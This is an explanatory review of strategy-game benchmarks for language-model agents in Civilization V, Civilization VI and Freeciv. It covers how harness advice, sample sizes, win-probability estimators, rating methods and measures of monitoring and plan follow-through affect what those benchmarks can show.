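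Under this design, the model has to decide in advance when a threat should interrupt a Settler. One agent misjudged the threat when five new Settlers each disappeared soon after completion. It blamed enemy attacks and twice added escorts, which didn't help. The agent then learned from the game's log that the cities had disbanded the Settlers because they could not feed them. It changed its rule to require spare food and confirmed in a replay that a new Settler survived. Its final program still won only 2 of 16 games.

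Writing such a program tests a model's ability to experiment and to turn what it learns into general rules. It doesn't show how the model would respond to a surprise during play, since the program can only follow rules it already has. The program uses no tokens while playing, but developing it can take a lot of time and computation. One GPT-5.6 Sol session ran for about 190 hours, made 50,000 tool calls and tried about 300 versions, but its final program won no games. Two other sessions with the same model and settings produced programs that won 12 and 16 games.

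Each model also used its own company's coding software as its harness, which Huang and Xiao acknowledge could account for some of the difference between companies. The software is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4.7 and 100 per cent, but measuring its effect would require testing both models in the same harness.

### Does expert advice spoil the test?

A critic could object that a harness full of expert advice tests the advice rather than the model. SAGA's instructions tell a Settler to found a city on any acceptable tile at least four tiles from the nearest city, and to found one regardless after five turns of walking. They tell unit controllers to do "NO STRATEGIC THINKING". The SAGA team writes that models cannot reliably set goals or draw lessons without such human guidance. Vox Deorum also includes advice, describing when to consider each strategy on its list.

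SAGA's scores partly support this objection. With GPT-4o-mini it averaged 51.2, more than any of the other five agents averaged with the stronger model. SAGA's average comes from only five games, and their scores varied widely, but in this comparison the harness seems to have mattered more than the model. The Settler rules can't explain SAGA's lead, because all six agents used the same unit controllers. The advice in SAGA's planning and goal-setting instructions might explain it, but the team never tested SAGA without that advice.

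The usual reply is that agents at work also depend on instructions, tools and checks that people have written. The Civilization V CivBench paper compares its benchmark to a written exam, which tests skill with a pen as well as knowledge of the subject. This is a good reason to test whole systems, since someone choosing an agent for a job needs to know how the whole system performs, but it is weaker support for conclusions about the model itself. If a written rule tells the model whether to build a Settler or a defender, a good choice doesn't show that the model could have made it without the rule, and in a new situation there may be no rule to follow.

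Advice also helps only if the model can apply it. On a poor map, SAGA with GPT-4o-mini scored 31, 37, 61, 37 and 35 over five games. It correctly noted in its analyses that it was building too many soldiers, but it kept building them. The agents in the Civilization VI CivBench checked on their rivals less often than their playbook recommended. In the Civilization V CivBench, summaries written by another model raised some models' ratings but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

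Researchers can separate the model's contribution from the harness's better than most of these studies do. They can run several models in each of several harnesses, so that they can vary one while holding the other fixed. They can replace the model with random or default choices, as the null agent does, to measure how well the rest of the software plays without it. They can also use Freeciv's adjustable rules to make a piece of advice wrong, for example by making cities profitable only when they are close together. An agent that still kept its Settlers four tiles apart would be following the advice, while one that noticed the change and moved them closer would be making the decision itself.

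## How can a game of hundreds of turns be scored fairly?

Testing several models in several harnesses takes many games, because even a game of hundreds of turns gives each player only one final result. In a game with eight equally good players, each has a 12.5 per cent chance of winning, so a strong model will lose most of its games and a weak one will sometimes win.

### How many games does a win rate need?

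Suppose one model wins 12.5 per cent of its games and another wins 25 per cent. A researcher who doesn't know these rates has to infer the difference from results. Researchers commonly plan for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, called 80 per cent *power*, and accept a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference between models that are equally good. The number of games each model needs is then about

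n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates and 7.85 follows from the chosen 80 and 5 per cent. For win rates of 12.5 and 25 per cent, n is 7.85 × 0.297 / 0.0156, or about 150.

In the Civilization VI CivBench, Andrews and colleagues paid model providers $31 to $229 per game, so small differences quickly become too expensive to measure.

| Win rates compared | Games per model | Cost per model at $31 a game | Cost per model at $229 a game |
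|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% and 25% | 150 | $4,650 | $34,350 |
| 12.5% and 20% | 380 | $11,780 | $87,020 |
| 12.5% and 15% | 3,000 | $93,000 | $687,000 |

Each game also took two to eight hours, so 150 games would take one computer 12 to 50 days. The team's 23 games produced three wins, far too few to rank the models.

Some matches cost even more. ClashAI, a website that streams Freeciv matches between language models, spent $1,200 on a single match with Claude Opus 4.6 before it reduced its settings. (Its contest is also called CivBench, but is unrelated to the two other benchmarks with that name.) ClashAI's tournament is a single-elimination bracket of eight models. If each round were a single match and the best model had a 60 per cent chance of beating any opponent, it would win all three rounds only about 22 per cent of the time (0.6³), so a weaker model would usually win the tournament.

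### Estimating who is ahead on every turn

Sports analysts also have few results to work with, and they often estimate each team's chance of winning from the current state of the match. The Civilization V CivBench does this for every player on every turn. It runs on Chen and colleagues' Vox Deorum system, so the language models set only the strategy.

The benchmark covers 307 eight-player games with seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen-3.5. Most games had six players guided by language models and two run entirely by the built-in AI. Putting several model-guided players in the same game produced 1,674 records of a language model playing a full game. Running the models cost about $10,500, or $34 a game, partly because all but Claude Sonnet 4.5 have openly available weights and are fairly cheap to run.

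The team added 194 games in which the built-in AI played every side, and 50 with the null agent, whose strategic settings stay at their defaults. It then trained *estimators*, statistical models that predict the eventual winner from 23 features of each player's position on a single turn.

| Area | Features |
|---|---|
| Science | Technologies the leader has and this player lacks; science output |
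| Culture | Social policies the leader has and this player lacks; culture output; tourism |
| Economy | Gold income; production |
| Growth | Cities; food; population |
| Religion | Faith output; share of the world's cities following the player's religion |
| Influence | Votes in the world congress; allied city-states; defensive pacts; declared friendships |
| War | Military strength; share of the army limit in use; current wars; recent truces |
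| Welfare | Happiness; war weariness |
| Score | Share of all players' in-game score |

Many of the features are relative, because a player with 40 technologies could be far ahead on turn 150 but far behind on turn 300. Most of the estimators also receive the turn number as a fraction of the game's maximum length.

Chen and colleagues compared seven estimators. The simplest uses only each player's share of the total score. The next, a logistic regression, adds up all 23 features with fixed weights. The more complex ones can learn combinations, such as an army that matters only when the economy can support it. Three of them also consider all eight players together. They give each player a strength u and convert the strengths into chances of winning:

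pᵢ = e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + … + e^(u₈))

If one player has a strength of 1 and the other seven have 0, the first has a 28 per cent chance and the others about 10 per cent each. The eight chances always add up to 100 per cent, so one player's estimate can rise only if someone else's falls. For its main results, the team chose an estimator that is a small neural network and also compares the players' positions before assigning strengths.

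### Three checks on the estimates

The first check, *predictive validity*, is whether the estimates match the results. One measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of winning and the outcome, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A lower score is better. Giving every player a 12.5 per cent chance on every turn produces a score of 0.109.

The team tested each estimator on games left out of its training data. In a harder test, the team separated games with language models from games without them, then trained the estimators on one kind and tested them on the other.

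| Estimator | Brier score, ordinary test | Brier score, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| In-game score only | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| Logistic regression, 23 features | 0.085 | 0.087 |
| Chosen neural network | 0.079 | 0.085 |

All the estimators became more accurate as the games went on. On average, the score alone achieved about 70 per cent of the neural network's improvement over giving every player an equal chance of winning. But late in the game, the score predicted the winner well only when that player won by conquest. Players who won by science, culture or diplomacy often didn't have the highest score, much like the better positions in Freeciv's scoreboard traps. A benchmark that ranked models by score would therefore favour those that pursue conquest.

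*Construct validity* means that the estimator relies on features that make strategic sense. In the logistic regression, the strongest signal is the technology gap, with a coefficient of −0.69. Falling behind by one more standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) roughly halves a player's odds of winning if the other features stay the same. A high share of the score raises the odds, and a gap in social policies lowers them. Higher science output slightly lowers the predicted chance of winning, which looks wrong but is probably because science output overlaps with other features, such as technologies already discovered.

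For the neural network, the team shuffled one group of features at a time between turns and measured how much the predictions worsened. Growth, score and influence mattered, but shuffling the war features had little effect, even in games that ended in conquest. The in-game score may already reflect successful conquest. The estimator also evaluates each turn separately, so it has no record of whether an army of a given size has just taken three cities or lost them.

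The last check, *convergent validity*, is whether different estimators produce the same ranking. Chen and colleagues calculated ratings from each of the seven estimators, and the average correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.925. This agreement shows that the choice of estimator matters little. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, because all seven learned from the same games and largely the same features, and could share mistakes.

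### From chances to ratings

The team summarizes a game by averaging each player's estimated chances over all the game's turns, giving later turns more weight. The following simplified example has two of the eight players and four turns.

| Point in the game | Weight | Player A's chance | Player B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.25 | 20% | 10% |
| Halfway | 0.50 | 30% | 10% |
| Three quarters | 0.75 | 40% | 20% |
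| End | 1.00 | 40% | 50% |
| Weighted average | | 36% | 29% |

The team then divides each average by the highest in the game, so A gets 1.00 and B gets 0.81. But if B wins by finishing a spaceship, B would still rank below A. Chen and colleagues therefore correct the standings to put the winner first, which they had to do in 146 of the 551 games (26.5 per cent).

That is a large share, although some mismatches are inevitable, since a player with a 60 per cent chance should still lose 40 per cent of the time. Others may be due to the features. None of the 23 records spaceship parts, so the estimates may rise too late when a player is about to win by science. Removing the correction left the top ten places in the final ranking unchanged, and only a few neighbours lower down swapped places.

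The next step adjusts for each player's civilization, because some civilizations have better special abilities and the random assignment wasn't perfectly balanced. This adjustment matters more than the winner's correction, since skipping it can move a setup two or three places in the ranking.

Finally, the team converts the standings into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which *CoArena* (2026) traces back to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess tournaments. Each player gets one rating, r, and the chance that A finishes ahead of B is

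P(A ahead of B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

A player's chance of beating an opponent is 50 per cent when their ratings are equal and 64 per cent with a 100-point advantage. Eight players form 28 pairs, so one game provides 28 comparisons rather than just the name of the winner. The comparisons are not independent, though, because one player's lucky start affects seven of them.

### What the ratings show

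The built-in AI has a rating of 1500, and the null agent has 1339. Each language model played in two setups. In one, it read the full report on the game each turn. In the other, GPT-OSS-120B first condensed the details about cities, armies and events into short briefings, and the playing model could tell it what to focus on. These are the ratings of the three models that changed most:

| Model | Full report | Briefings | Change |
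|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 | +67 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 1421 | 1496 | +75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 | −99 |

MiniMax-M2.5 with briefings scored 1491. Only four setups, this one and the best setup of each model in the table, showed no statistically significant difference from the built-in AI. Kimi-K2.5's three-point lead over the built-in AI corresponds to finishing ahead of it in 50.4 per cent of pairings.

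The effect of the briefings would have been very hard to detect from wins alone. If the ratings also predict outright wins, a player rated 67 points above seven equal opponents would win about 17 per cent of games, compared with 12.5 per cent if all eight were equal. Detecting that difference would take more than 800 games for each setup, but Kimi-K2.5 played 167.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop is harder to explain. Summaries from a weaker model may omit details that a stronger model could have used. Models that gave the briefers more instructions tended to benefit more, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed them often and still got worse. It played only 28 games, so the size of its drop is less certain than the changes for the other two models.

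Chen and colleagues also gave each setup a separate rating for each kind of victory it mainly pursued. MiniMax-M2.5 with the full report reached 1713 when it pursued diplomacy, and Kimi-K2.5 with briefings reached 1612 when it pursued conquest. These ratings come from only 15 and 17 games, and Chen and colleagues elsewhere give MiniMax-M2.5's diplomatic rating as about 1660. With 14 setups and four kinds of victory, a few very high ratings could arise by chance. A model may also choose diplomacy mainly when it already has many allies. A high rating would then show that it recognized a good position, but not that it was especially skilled at diplomacy.

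### Commitment and changes of plan

The benchmark can also track how the models try to win, because their output includes the type of victory they are pursuing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65 per cent of the game pursuing science with the full report and 78 per cent with briefings. GPT-OSS-120B with briefings spent 52 per cent on diplomacy. MiniMax-M2.5 spent most of its time on culture (36 to 42 per cent) and conquest (about 33 per cent).

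Chen and colleagues define *commitment* as the share of time a player spends on its main route, compared with the built-in AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded the built-in AI by 17 to 22 percentage points. Commitment can be a strength in these games, but players committed to the same route can hinder each other. Both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually played in the same game, and in nearly 90 per cent of the model's 28 games both were strongly committed to science. They were therefore competing with each other on the same route, which may have lowered both ratings.

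Most language models changed their intended victory two to six times a game after turn 25, compared with about 20 times for the built-in AI. The models mostly changed plans when their estimated chance of winning was already below 12.5 per cent, the average in an eight-player game. They may have waited too long, or sensibly kept to a plan until it clearly failed. A researcher could test which by loading the same saved position twice and making the model switch plans in only one copy.

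These habits seem to depend more on the model than on the setup. A model's pattern of switching from one route to another was similar with and without briefings (average correlation 0.76), but the patterns of different models were almost unrelated (0.07). Two models with nearly the same rating can therefore play very differently, and that difference may matter more than a few rating points to someone choosing an agent.

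### Ratings depend on the opponents

A player's rating depends on which opponents it meets. Suppose A beats B 80 per cent of the time, B beats C 80 per cent of the time, and C beats A 80 per cent of the time. With one of each, all three win half their games and get the same rating. If three more copies of B join, A wins 68 per cent of its games and C only 32 per cent, though neither has changed how it plays. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this weakness of Elo ratings as vulnerability to redundancy. CivBench also uses Elo ratings.

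Empire-building games could easily produce cycles in which each strategy beats one rival and loses to another. A player who puts everything into science might usually beat a cautious builder but lose to an early attacker, while the attacker might lose its army against the builder's defences and then lose the game. Adding several science-focused models to the pool would then raise the attacker's rating.

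In the Civilization V CivBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played only against GLM-4.7, GPT-OSS-120B and the built-in AI, and never met Kimi-K2.5, Qwen-3.5, MiniMax-M2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2. The six-point gap between the best setups of Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore based entirely on their results against shared opponents. Chen and colleagues accept that the ratings depend on the schedule and the pool of players, but argue that a useful benchmark has to rate a new player without replaying every pairing.

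Researchers can at least keep using the same pool of opponents. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), which tests agents on 12 competitive games, rates every new agent against a frozen set of opponents with fixed ratings, so agents tested months apart can be compared. But the results still apply only to those opponents, and an agent that trains against them can learn their weaknesses.

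### Should an estimator judge the games it learned from?

The estimators learned to recognize winning positions from the same group of players they rate. If a future model wins in a new way, perhaps by keeping a small empire and putting all its production into a spaceship at the last moment, the estimators may rate its position as poor for most of the game. The winner's correction would help the model in games it won, but not in games it narrowly lost.

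In the harder test, where the estimators had to predict a different kind of game, the neural network's advantage over the score alone fell from 0.009 to 0.004 on the Brier score. Part of that decline may come from having fewer training games, but it still suggests that much of what the network learned beyond the score is specific to the players in those games.

Poker researchers use estimates in a way that avoids this bias. Their methods keep the actual result and subtract only an estimate of luck. In Civilization, a researcher could do the same for the quality of the starting position:

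corrected result = result − (estimated chance from this start − average estimated chance over all starts)

If the average start gives a 12.5 per cent chance of winning and a player begins with 20 per cent, subtracting the difference makes a win count as 0.925 and a loss as −0.075. These corrections average out to zero over many games, so a bad estimator of the starting chances makes the method less useful but doesn't favour any player. The researcher can calculate the average chance beforehand by generating thousands of maps without playing them.

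*AIVAT* (2016), which corrects for the players' known strategies as well as for chance, reached the same statistical certainty in poker with a tenth of the data. The gain in an empire-building game would probably be much smaller if a researcher corrected only for the start. With the best weighting, the correction removes a fraction of the variance equal to the square of the correlation between estimate and result. A researcher who would otherwise need 150 games would need about 137 with a correlation of 0.3, and about half as many with a correlation of 0.7. CivBench gets far more information from each game, but its scores carry any bias in its estimators.

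Even the poker methods can fail if someone adjusts the estimator after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed this using 10,000 hands played by the poker program Pluribus and human professionals. They tuned an estimator on those same hands until every player appeared to win at an enormous rate, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With different tuning, they could make any player appear to have won or lost. They conclude that researchers should finalize the estimator before looking at the data.

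The Civilization V CivBench partly follows this rule. No estimator scored a game it had trained on, and the team chose its neural network because its errors were the most even across victory conditions, not because of the ranking it produced. But the team tuned and selected the estimators using the same 551 games it later summarized. It could freeze the estimator before new models join, although the estimator would gradually become outdated as models play in new ways.

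The number of games also limits how accurate an estimator can be. A game of Civilization V produces thousands of rows of data, one for each player on each turn, but only one winner. *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2024) measured this effect in a simplified version of American football, where the true chance of winning could be calculated. About 230,000 plays from 4,101 games gave only as much information as 56 per cent of that number of independent plays. With half as many games, the figure fell to 31 per cent. Standard methods also understated the uncertainty. Their 90 per cent intervals contained the true chance of winning only 60 to 76 per cent of the time.

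Football and Civilization are too different for these percentages to apply to both, but the Civilization V estimators were trained on just 551 games. Random errors matter less for ratings than for any single estimate, because they tend to cancel out over many turns and games. But if an estimator consistently undervalues one route to victory, models that usually take that route will be rated too low, however many games they play.

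### How soon does a rating settle?

Chen and colleagues tested how quickly the ratings stabilize by adding a setup's games one at a time and recalculating. The rating for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the full report settled close to the built-in AI's within 20 games. Qwen-3.5's rating was near 1550 after a few strong early games, then fell to about 1450 after 20 games and about 1425 after 50 to 60. Kimi-K2.5's rating fluctuated until about its fortieth game and settled after 50 to 60.

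This is much better than the 150 games needed to show that one model wins twice as often as another. But Qwen-3.5's early rating was off by about 125 points, more than any change the briefings caused. A team that stopped after five or ten games could have concluded that Qwen-3.5 was clearly better than the built-in AI, although its final rating is well below the built-in AI's. A stable rating can also be wrong, since more games of the same kind don't remove the effects of the opponents or the estimator.

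The ratings are already dated, because stronger models have been released since and nobody appears to have published a newer run of the Civilization V CivBench. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted events in Freeciv games but did not play them. Models have improved quickly at another long strategy game, the single-player card game Slay the Spire. Simon Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that frontier models could barely beat it a few months earlier, but now win more than 90 per cent of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20 per cent at the hardest.

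GPT-6 Astra's programs have already won every one-on-one game against Freeciv's built-in AI at normal difficulty. If a new model dominated Civilization V in the same way, the rating method would need to change. *CoArena* explains that the Bradley-Terry model gives definite ratings only if a chain of wins and a chain of losses connect every player to every other. If a player always finishes first, raising its rating always improves the fit, so no finite rating is best. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* keeps ratings finite by adding one imaginary draw to every agent's record. However, an undefeated agent's rating then depends partly on how many games it has played, and measuring its true strength still requires stronger opponents.

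## What does the record of play show that the result does not?

A rating measures how well an agent plays but doesn't explain why it loses. To explain a loss, a researcher needs to know what the agent knew at each point, what it could have found out, and whether it followed its plan. Andrews and colleagues designed the Civilization VI CivBench to record this. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, each run contains the game state on every turn, every tool call the agent made, and its notes.

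### What the agent sees

Twenty-seven of the harness's 76 tools look up information. The others give orders to units and cities, conduct diplomacy, set research and policies, manage religion, or save the game and end the turn. Ordinary code turns the game's data into short written reports, so the same request in the same position always returns the same report.

Most information reaches the agent only when it asks. If it overlooks an army, the log therefore shows whether the army was hidden in unexplored land or whether the agent could have seen it with a call it never made. Andrews and colleagues give this example from turn 87, with the agent playing Scythia:

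| Call | What the agent receives or writes |
|---|---|
| Overview of the game | Its score is 198, against 245 for Babylon, 187 for France and 156 for Korea. It has 156 gold and earns 12 more each turn. |
| List of units | A horse archer can shoot at a nearby barbarian warrior. |
| Attack with the horse archer | The forecast is about 45 damage. The attack does 47 and leaves the warrior with 53 of its 100 health points. |
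| End of turn, with a diary entry | Babylon leads by 47 points. Finish off the warrior on turn 88 and found a city on turn 89. |

Before attacking, the agent reasons that the warrior threatens an undefended Settler and that the archer can shoot it without being hit back. It deals sensibly with the danger it can see. By the end of these calls it also knows every rival's score, but not how close any of them is to winning, which takes a separate call. A rival could be near a religious or cultural victory without standing out in the scores. (The diary entry also mentions needing a third city, while a fuller overview of the same turn lists four. Either the agent's notes were wrong or the example is partly made up.)

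In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, Liam Wilkinson (2026), one of the benchmark's two lead authors, points out that a person takes in the minimap, the notifications and the moving units without trying, while the agent has to decide to check each one. Wilkinson calls the resulting blindness the *sensorium effect*.

The comparison works well for an army beside a city, but less well for a rival's progress towards victory. Civilization VI players have to open the World Rankings panel to follow that progress, as Civilization Wiki explains. Unlike Civilization V, the game doesn't notify them when a rival reaches a milestone, so an inattentive person could miss the same threat.

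The harness compensates with a playbook of more than 200 lines, which the team refined over ten games and gave to every model. It recommends two cities by turn 40 and four or five by turn 100, and suggests spending any gold above 500 that has no planned use. It also advises the agent to review its diplomatic relations, the spread of religions, and everyone's progress towards all six kinds of victory every 20 turns. The team softened the strict rules of an early version into advice so that the models would make more of the decisions themselves.

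The playbook also tells the agent to end each turn with a five-part diary entry covering what happened, how the agent stands against its rivals, any trouble with the tools, its plans for the next five to ten turns, and its predictions.

### Three wins in 23 games

Andrews and colleagues ran the 23 games in April 2026. Nineteen used a scenario with one large continent at Prince difficulty, where the computer players get no bonuses. The other four used a smaller, snowflake-shaped map at the next difficulty, King, and only a military victory counted. All three wins were science victories in the easier scenario.

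| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats with no victory check in the last 20 turns | Plans carried out within 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | Too few to measure |

If the models were equally good, differences in wins at least this large would still turn up about half the time (p = 0.53). Dividing each agent's final score by the winner's score doesn't separate the models either (p = 0.59). Ranking them on wins would take far more games (see the previous section).

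The team also tested 13 other measures on the 19 games in the easier scenario. The clearest difference was in how much of the map each model had explored by turn 100 (p = 0.0065). But with 13 measures, one is fairly likely to look impressive by chance, and this result does not meet the usual corrected threshold of about 0.004.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both averaged 4.67 cities on turn 100, within the playbook's target, so city counts did not distinguish them. By turn 150 Claude's average score was 394 and GPT-5.4's was 320, mainly because Claude's science output grew faster, but games with the same model also varied widely.

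### How often the agents checked on their rivals

The first of the benchmark's two new measures is the *proactive monitoring rate*:

monitoring rate = calls that check the wider strategic situation / all calls except routine ones such as ending the turn

Monitoring includes looking up victory progress or diplomatic relations, but not listing one's own units. The monitoring rate ranged from 0.96 to 2.13 per cent across the four models and didn't rise towards the end of the game, when a rival is most likely to win.

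An agent that followed the playbook exactly could have a similarly low rate. A 300-turn game has 15 scheduled reviews of three calls each, or 45 calls. If the agent made 4,000 calls that count towards the rate, those 45 would be 1.1 per cent of them. Most calls in these games move units and manage cities, so monitoring would be a small share even for a careful player.

The evidence of neglect is that the models made the call to check victory progress an average of only 3.7 to 10 times a game. This explains the gaps of 30 to 75 turns described earlier, and may also explain the eight defeats in which the agent never checked in the last 20 turns.

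The agents checked during the last 20 turns in 12 of 20 defeats, or 60 per cent. The eight misses are about what such infrequent checking would produce, since an agent that checks every 30 turns has a two-in-three chance of checking during any given 20 turns, and one that checks every 75 turns has about a one-in-four chance. Their checking doesn't seem to have dropped off near the end, but it didn't increase as the danger grew.

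### The nuclear strike on Toulouse

In the game that gives Wilkinson's account its title, Claude Opus 4.6 played Portugal. By the middle of the game it had a trade network that dominated the map, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. Meanwhile, over about a hundred turns, French culture spread to every city on the map. By the time the agent recognized the threat, it could no longer stop France peacefully, and its countermeasures failed. On turn 305 it destroyed the French city of Toulouse with two nuclear devices. France still won, but by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

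The agent's routine overview shows its own culture output and every player's score, but not how many tourists France is attracting, so the agent would not have learned of the danger from it. On any turn, the agent could call the victory-progress tool, which covers every route to victory and includes information about rivals.

Suppose the hundred turns led up to the strike, so that the French advance began around turn 205. The playbook would have called for checks on turns 220, 240, 260, 280 and 300. An agent checking at the intervals typical of the 23 benchmark games would have made one to three checks. France's progress might have looked harmless on turn 220, but several checks in a row would have shown it rising.

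The date of the discovery matters because the peaceful remedies are slow. Portugal could have made a French culture victory harder by investing in its own culture to gain domestic tourists, and on turn 220 it would still have had 85 turns to do so. By turn 305, the agent was trying to undo by force a lead that had taken a hundred turns to build.

The strike also targeted the wrong threat. Delaying a rival changes the result only if it delays the rival's fastest route to victory, and France had another route that was fast enough to win. One call to the victory-progress tool covers all the routes, so a player checking on French culture could have seen the other threat too.

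The game illustrates the risk of inattention, but one game told in retrospect can't establish that inattention caused the defeat. Wilkinson writes that every countermeasure the agent tried to use was broken, and that Claude helped build the harness while testing it by playing. Faulty tools may explain part of the failure, and an earlier warning would not have repaired them. The next section considers whether the strike reveals a disposition to violence.

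Something similar happened in another of Wilkinson's games, where the agent played India and built a dominant science economy. France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns, long enough for at least three scheduled reviews. The agent had tools for tracking religion and was under standing instructions to use them.

### Would more checking have helped?

Andrews and colleagues say they haven't shown that more monitoring wins games. In 12 of the 20 defeats, the agent had checked during the last 20 turns. Some of those checks may have come too late, since a check on the final turn counts the same as one made 20 turns earlier. In other games, the agent may have seen the threat and failed to respond, or responded as well as anyone could. The count also covers only defeats, so it doesn't show whether the three winners checked more often.

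*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes two failures in agents that answer questions by searching documents. In a *retrieval gap*, the agent never finds the evidence it needs. In a *utilization gap*, it finds the evidence and still gets the answer wrong. The study found that the two need opposite remedies, and that stronger agents made cleaner searches rather than more of them. By analogy, the eight defeats without a late check involve a retrieval gap, which more checking would close. More checking would not help in any of the other 12 defeats where the agent saw the threat and ignored it, because those would involve a utilization gap.

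Failing to use available evidence may well be the larger problem for agents generally. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs on long tasks and found that in 72 per cent of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure. No agent acted on that evidence in 88 per cent of those cases, or about 63 per cent of all the failures.

Other results show how valuable the missing information can be. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested whether eight frontier agents would ask users about standing preferences they would need for later tasks. Giving the agents those preferences raised their accuracy on the later tasks by 62 to 77 percentage points. Yet the agents collected little of this information themselves, even when the researchers prompted or forced them to ask questions. If the same is true in Civilization, a more strongly worded playbook might not change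 much.

A direct test would start pairs of games from the same saved position and have the harness deliver a victory report every 20 turns in one game of each pair. Wins are so rare that comparing them would take many games, but the researchers could first measure whether agents changed their production or diplomacy within ten turns of receiving a warning in the report.

Andrews and colleagues didn't test a scripted player with the same tools. Such a program could make every check on schedule and follow the playbook's other advice mechanically. If it lost as often as the agents did, their neglect of those checks would look less important. Testing one would also show how much monitoring a game needs, which is hard to judge from the models alone.

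### How many plans the agents carried out

The second measure compares the plans in the diary with what the agent did next. For a window of K turns, it is

RAG@K = (plans carried out + ½ × plans partly carried out) / all plans

An agent scores 60 per cent if it carries out five of its ten plans and partly carries out two more. RAG stands for "reflection–action gap", but a higher score means better follow-through and so a smaller gap.

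Andrews and colleagues measured follow-through over ten turns because the playbook asks for plans covering the next five to ten. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest score, 48.2 per cent, but the most wins. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.8. There were so few wins that this could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to treat follow-through as a measure of playing strength.

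Plans that went undone for at least ten turns included founding a second city, building campuses (science districts) in new cities, and checking victory progress. Founding a city can become impossible if a rival takes the site, but checking victory progress takes a single call, so it is hard to think of a good reason to drop that plan.

The figures come from 142 plans in 27 diary entries from 13 games. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the plans and judged whether the agent had carried them out. One of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the plans and agreed with Haiku on 92. The selection of entries is a bigger weakness, because the team did not choose them at random and lost seven when Haiku's output was unreadable. Six of those seven came from GPT-5.4, so that model's score is especially uncertain.

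The agents carried out some plans late. Across all three models, the score rose from 40.8 per cent after five turns to 57.7 after ten and 63.4 after 20. The second ten turns added less than six points, so agents that hadn't acted on a plan within ten turns usually didn't act on it in the next ten either. After 20 turns, they had left 27.5 per cent of the plans undone and only partly carried out another 18.3 per cent.

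An agent can be right to abandon a plan. In the example from turn 87, the agent intends to found a city on turn 89. If three more barbarians appear on turn 88, it should keep the Settler at home, but the measure would count this as a failure. A researcher could learn more by checking whether the agent explained the change in a later diary entry. Replaying the saved position with and without the change would show whether it was wise.

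The diary may also lower the score. The sampled entries contain about five plans each, and the agent has to write a new entry every turn, so it writes ten more within the ten-turn window. A person who had to write a new list every day would probably include things they only half intended to do. The measure therefore includes plans that the playbook prompted, and an agent without that requirement might write fewer plans and carry out a larger share of them.

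Forgetting is another possible explanation. Once a plan has dropped out of the agent's recent text, the agent can see it again only by calling a tool to reread its old entries.

### Knowing what to do and doing it

Wilkinson turned to Civilization after making a quiz of 3,497 multiple-choice questions about British law and government. GPT-5 answered 99.26 per cent of them correctly, but that score was little evidence of whether a model could do the work of governing. Researchers had already found in other games that a model can know the right move and not make it.

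*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) called this the *knowing-doing gap*. It tested models on six games, including NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. GPT-4o often died in NetHack from eating rotten food, although it correctly described the danger when asked in a separate conversation. Models also left the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game. Some died of overeating even when their instructions advised against it, and the sensorium effect can't explain those deaths because the models had already been given the warning.

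*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap in a much simpler setting. The model, Gemma2 27B, repeatedly chose among buttons that paid out different random rewards. The researchers asked it to use a standard rule that adds a bonus to each button's average payout so far, with a larger bonus for buttons it had rarely tried, because they might turn out to be better. The model had to write out the rule, do the calculation and then press a button.

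The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. Even when it did, it pressed the best button it had already tried 58 per cent of the time, and the one its calculation favoured 21 per cent of the time. This is cleaner evidence than the Civilization diaries provide, because nothing that could justify a change of plan happened between the calculation and the choice.

Simple remedies also narrowed the gap. When the model had to try every button once at the start, it played almost as well as the rule. In training, a small reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons explored from 50 to 70 per cent. But Gemma2 27B is a fairly small model from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues caution that the largest models still need testing.

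Studies of newer models have found similar gaps. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models (Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B) write a plan, then gave it back to them as they worked. A program checked whether the agent completed every step in the planned order. The agents did so in 12 to 45 per cent of runs on three tests, covering household tasks, websites and software repair, and in 42 to 68 per cent on a fourth, which also involved websites.

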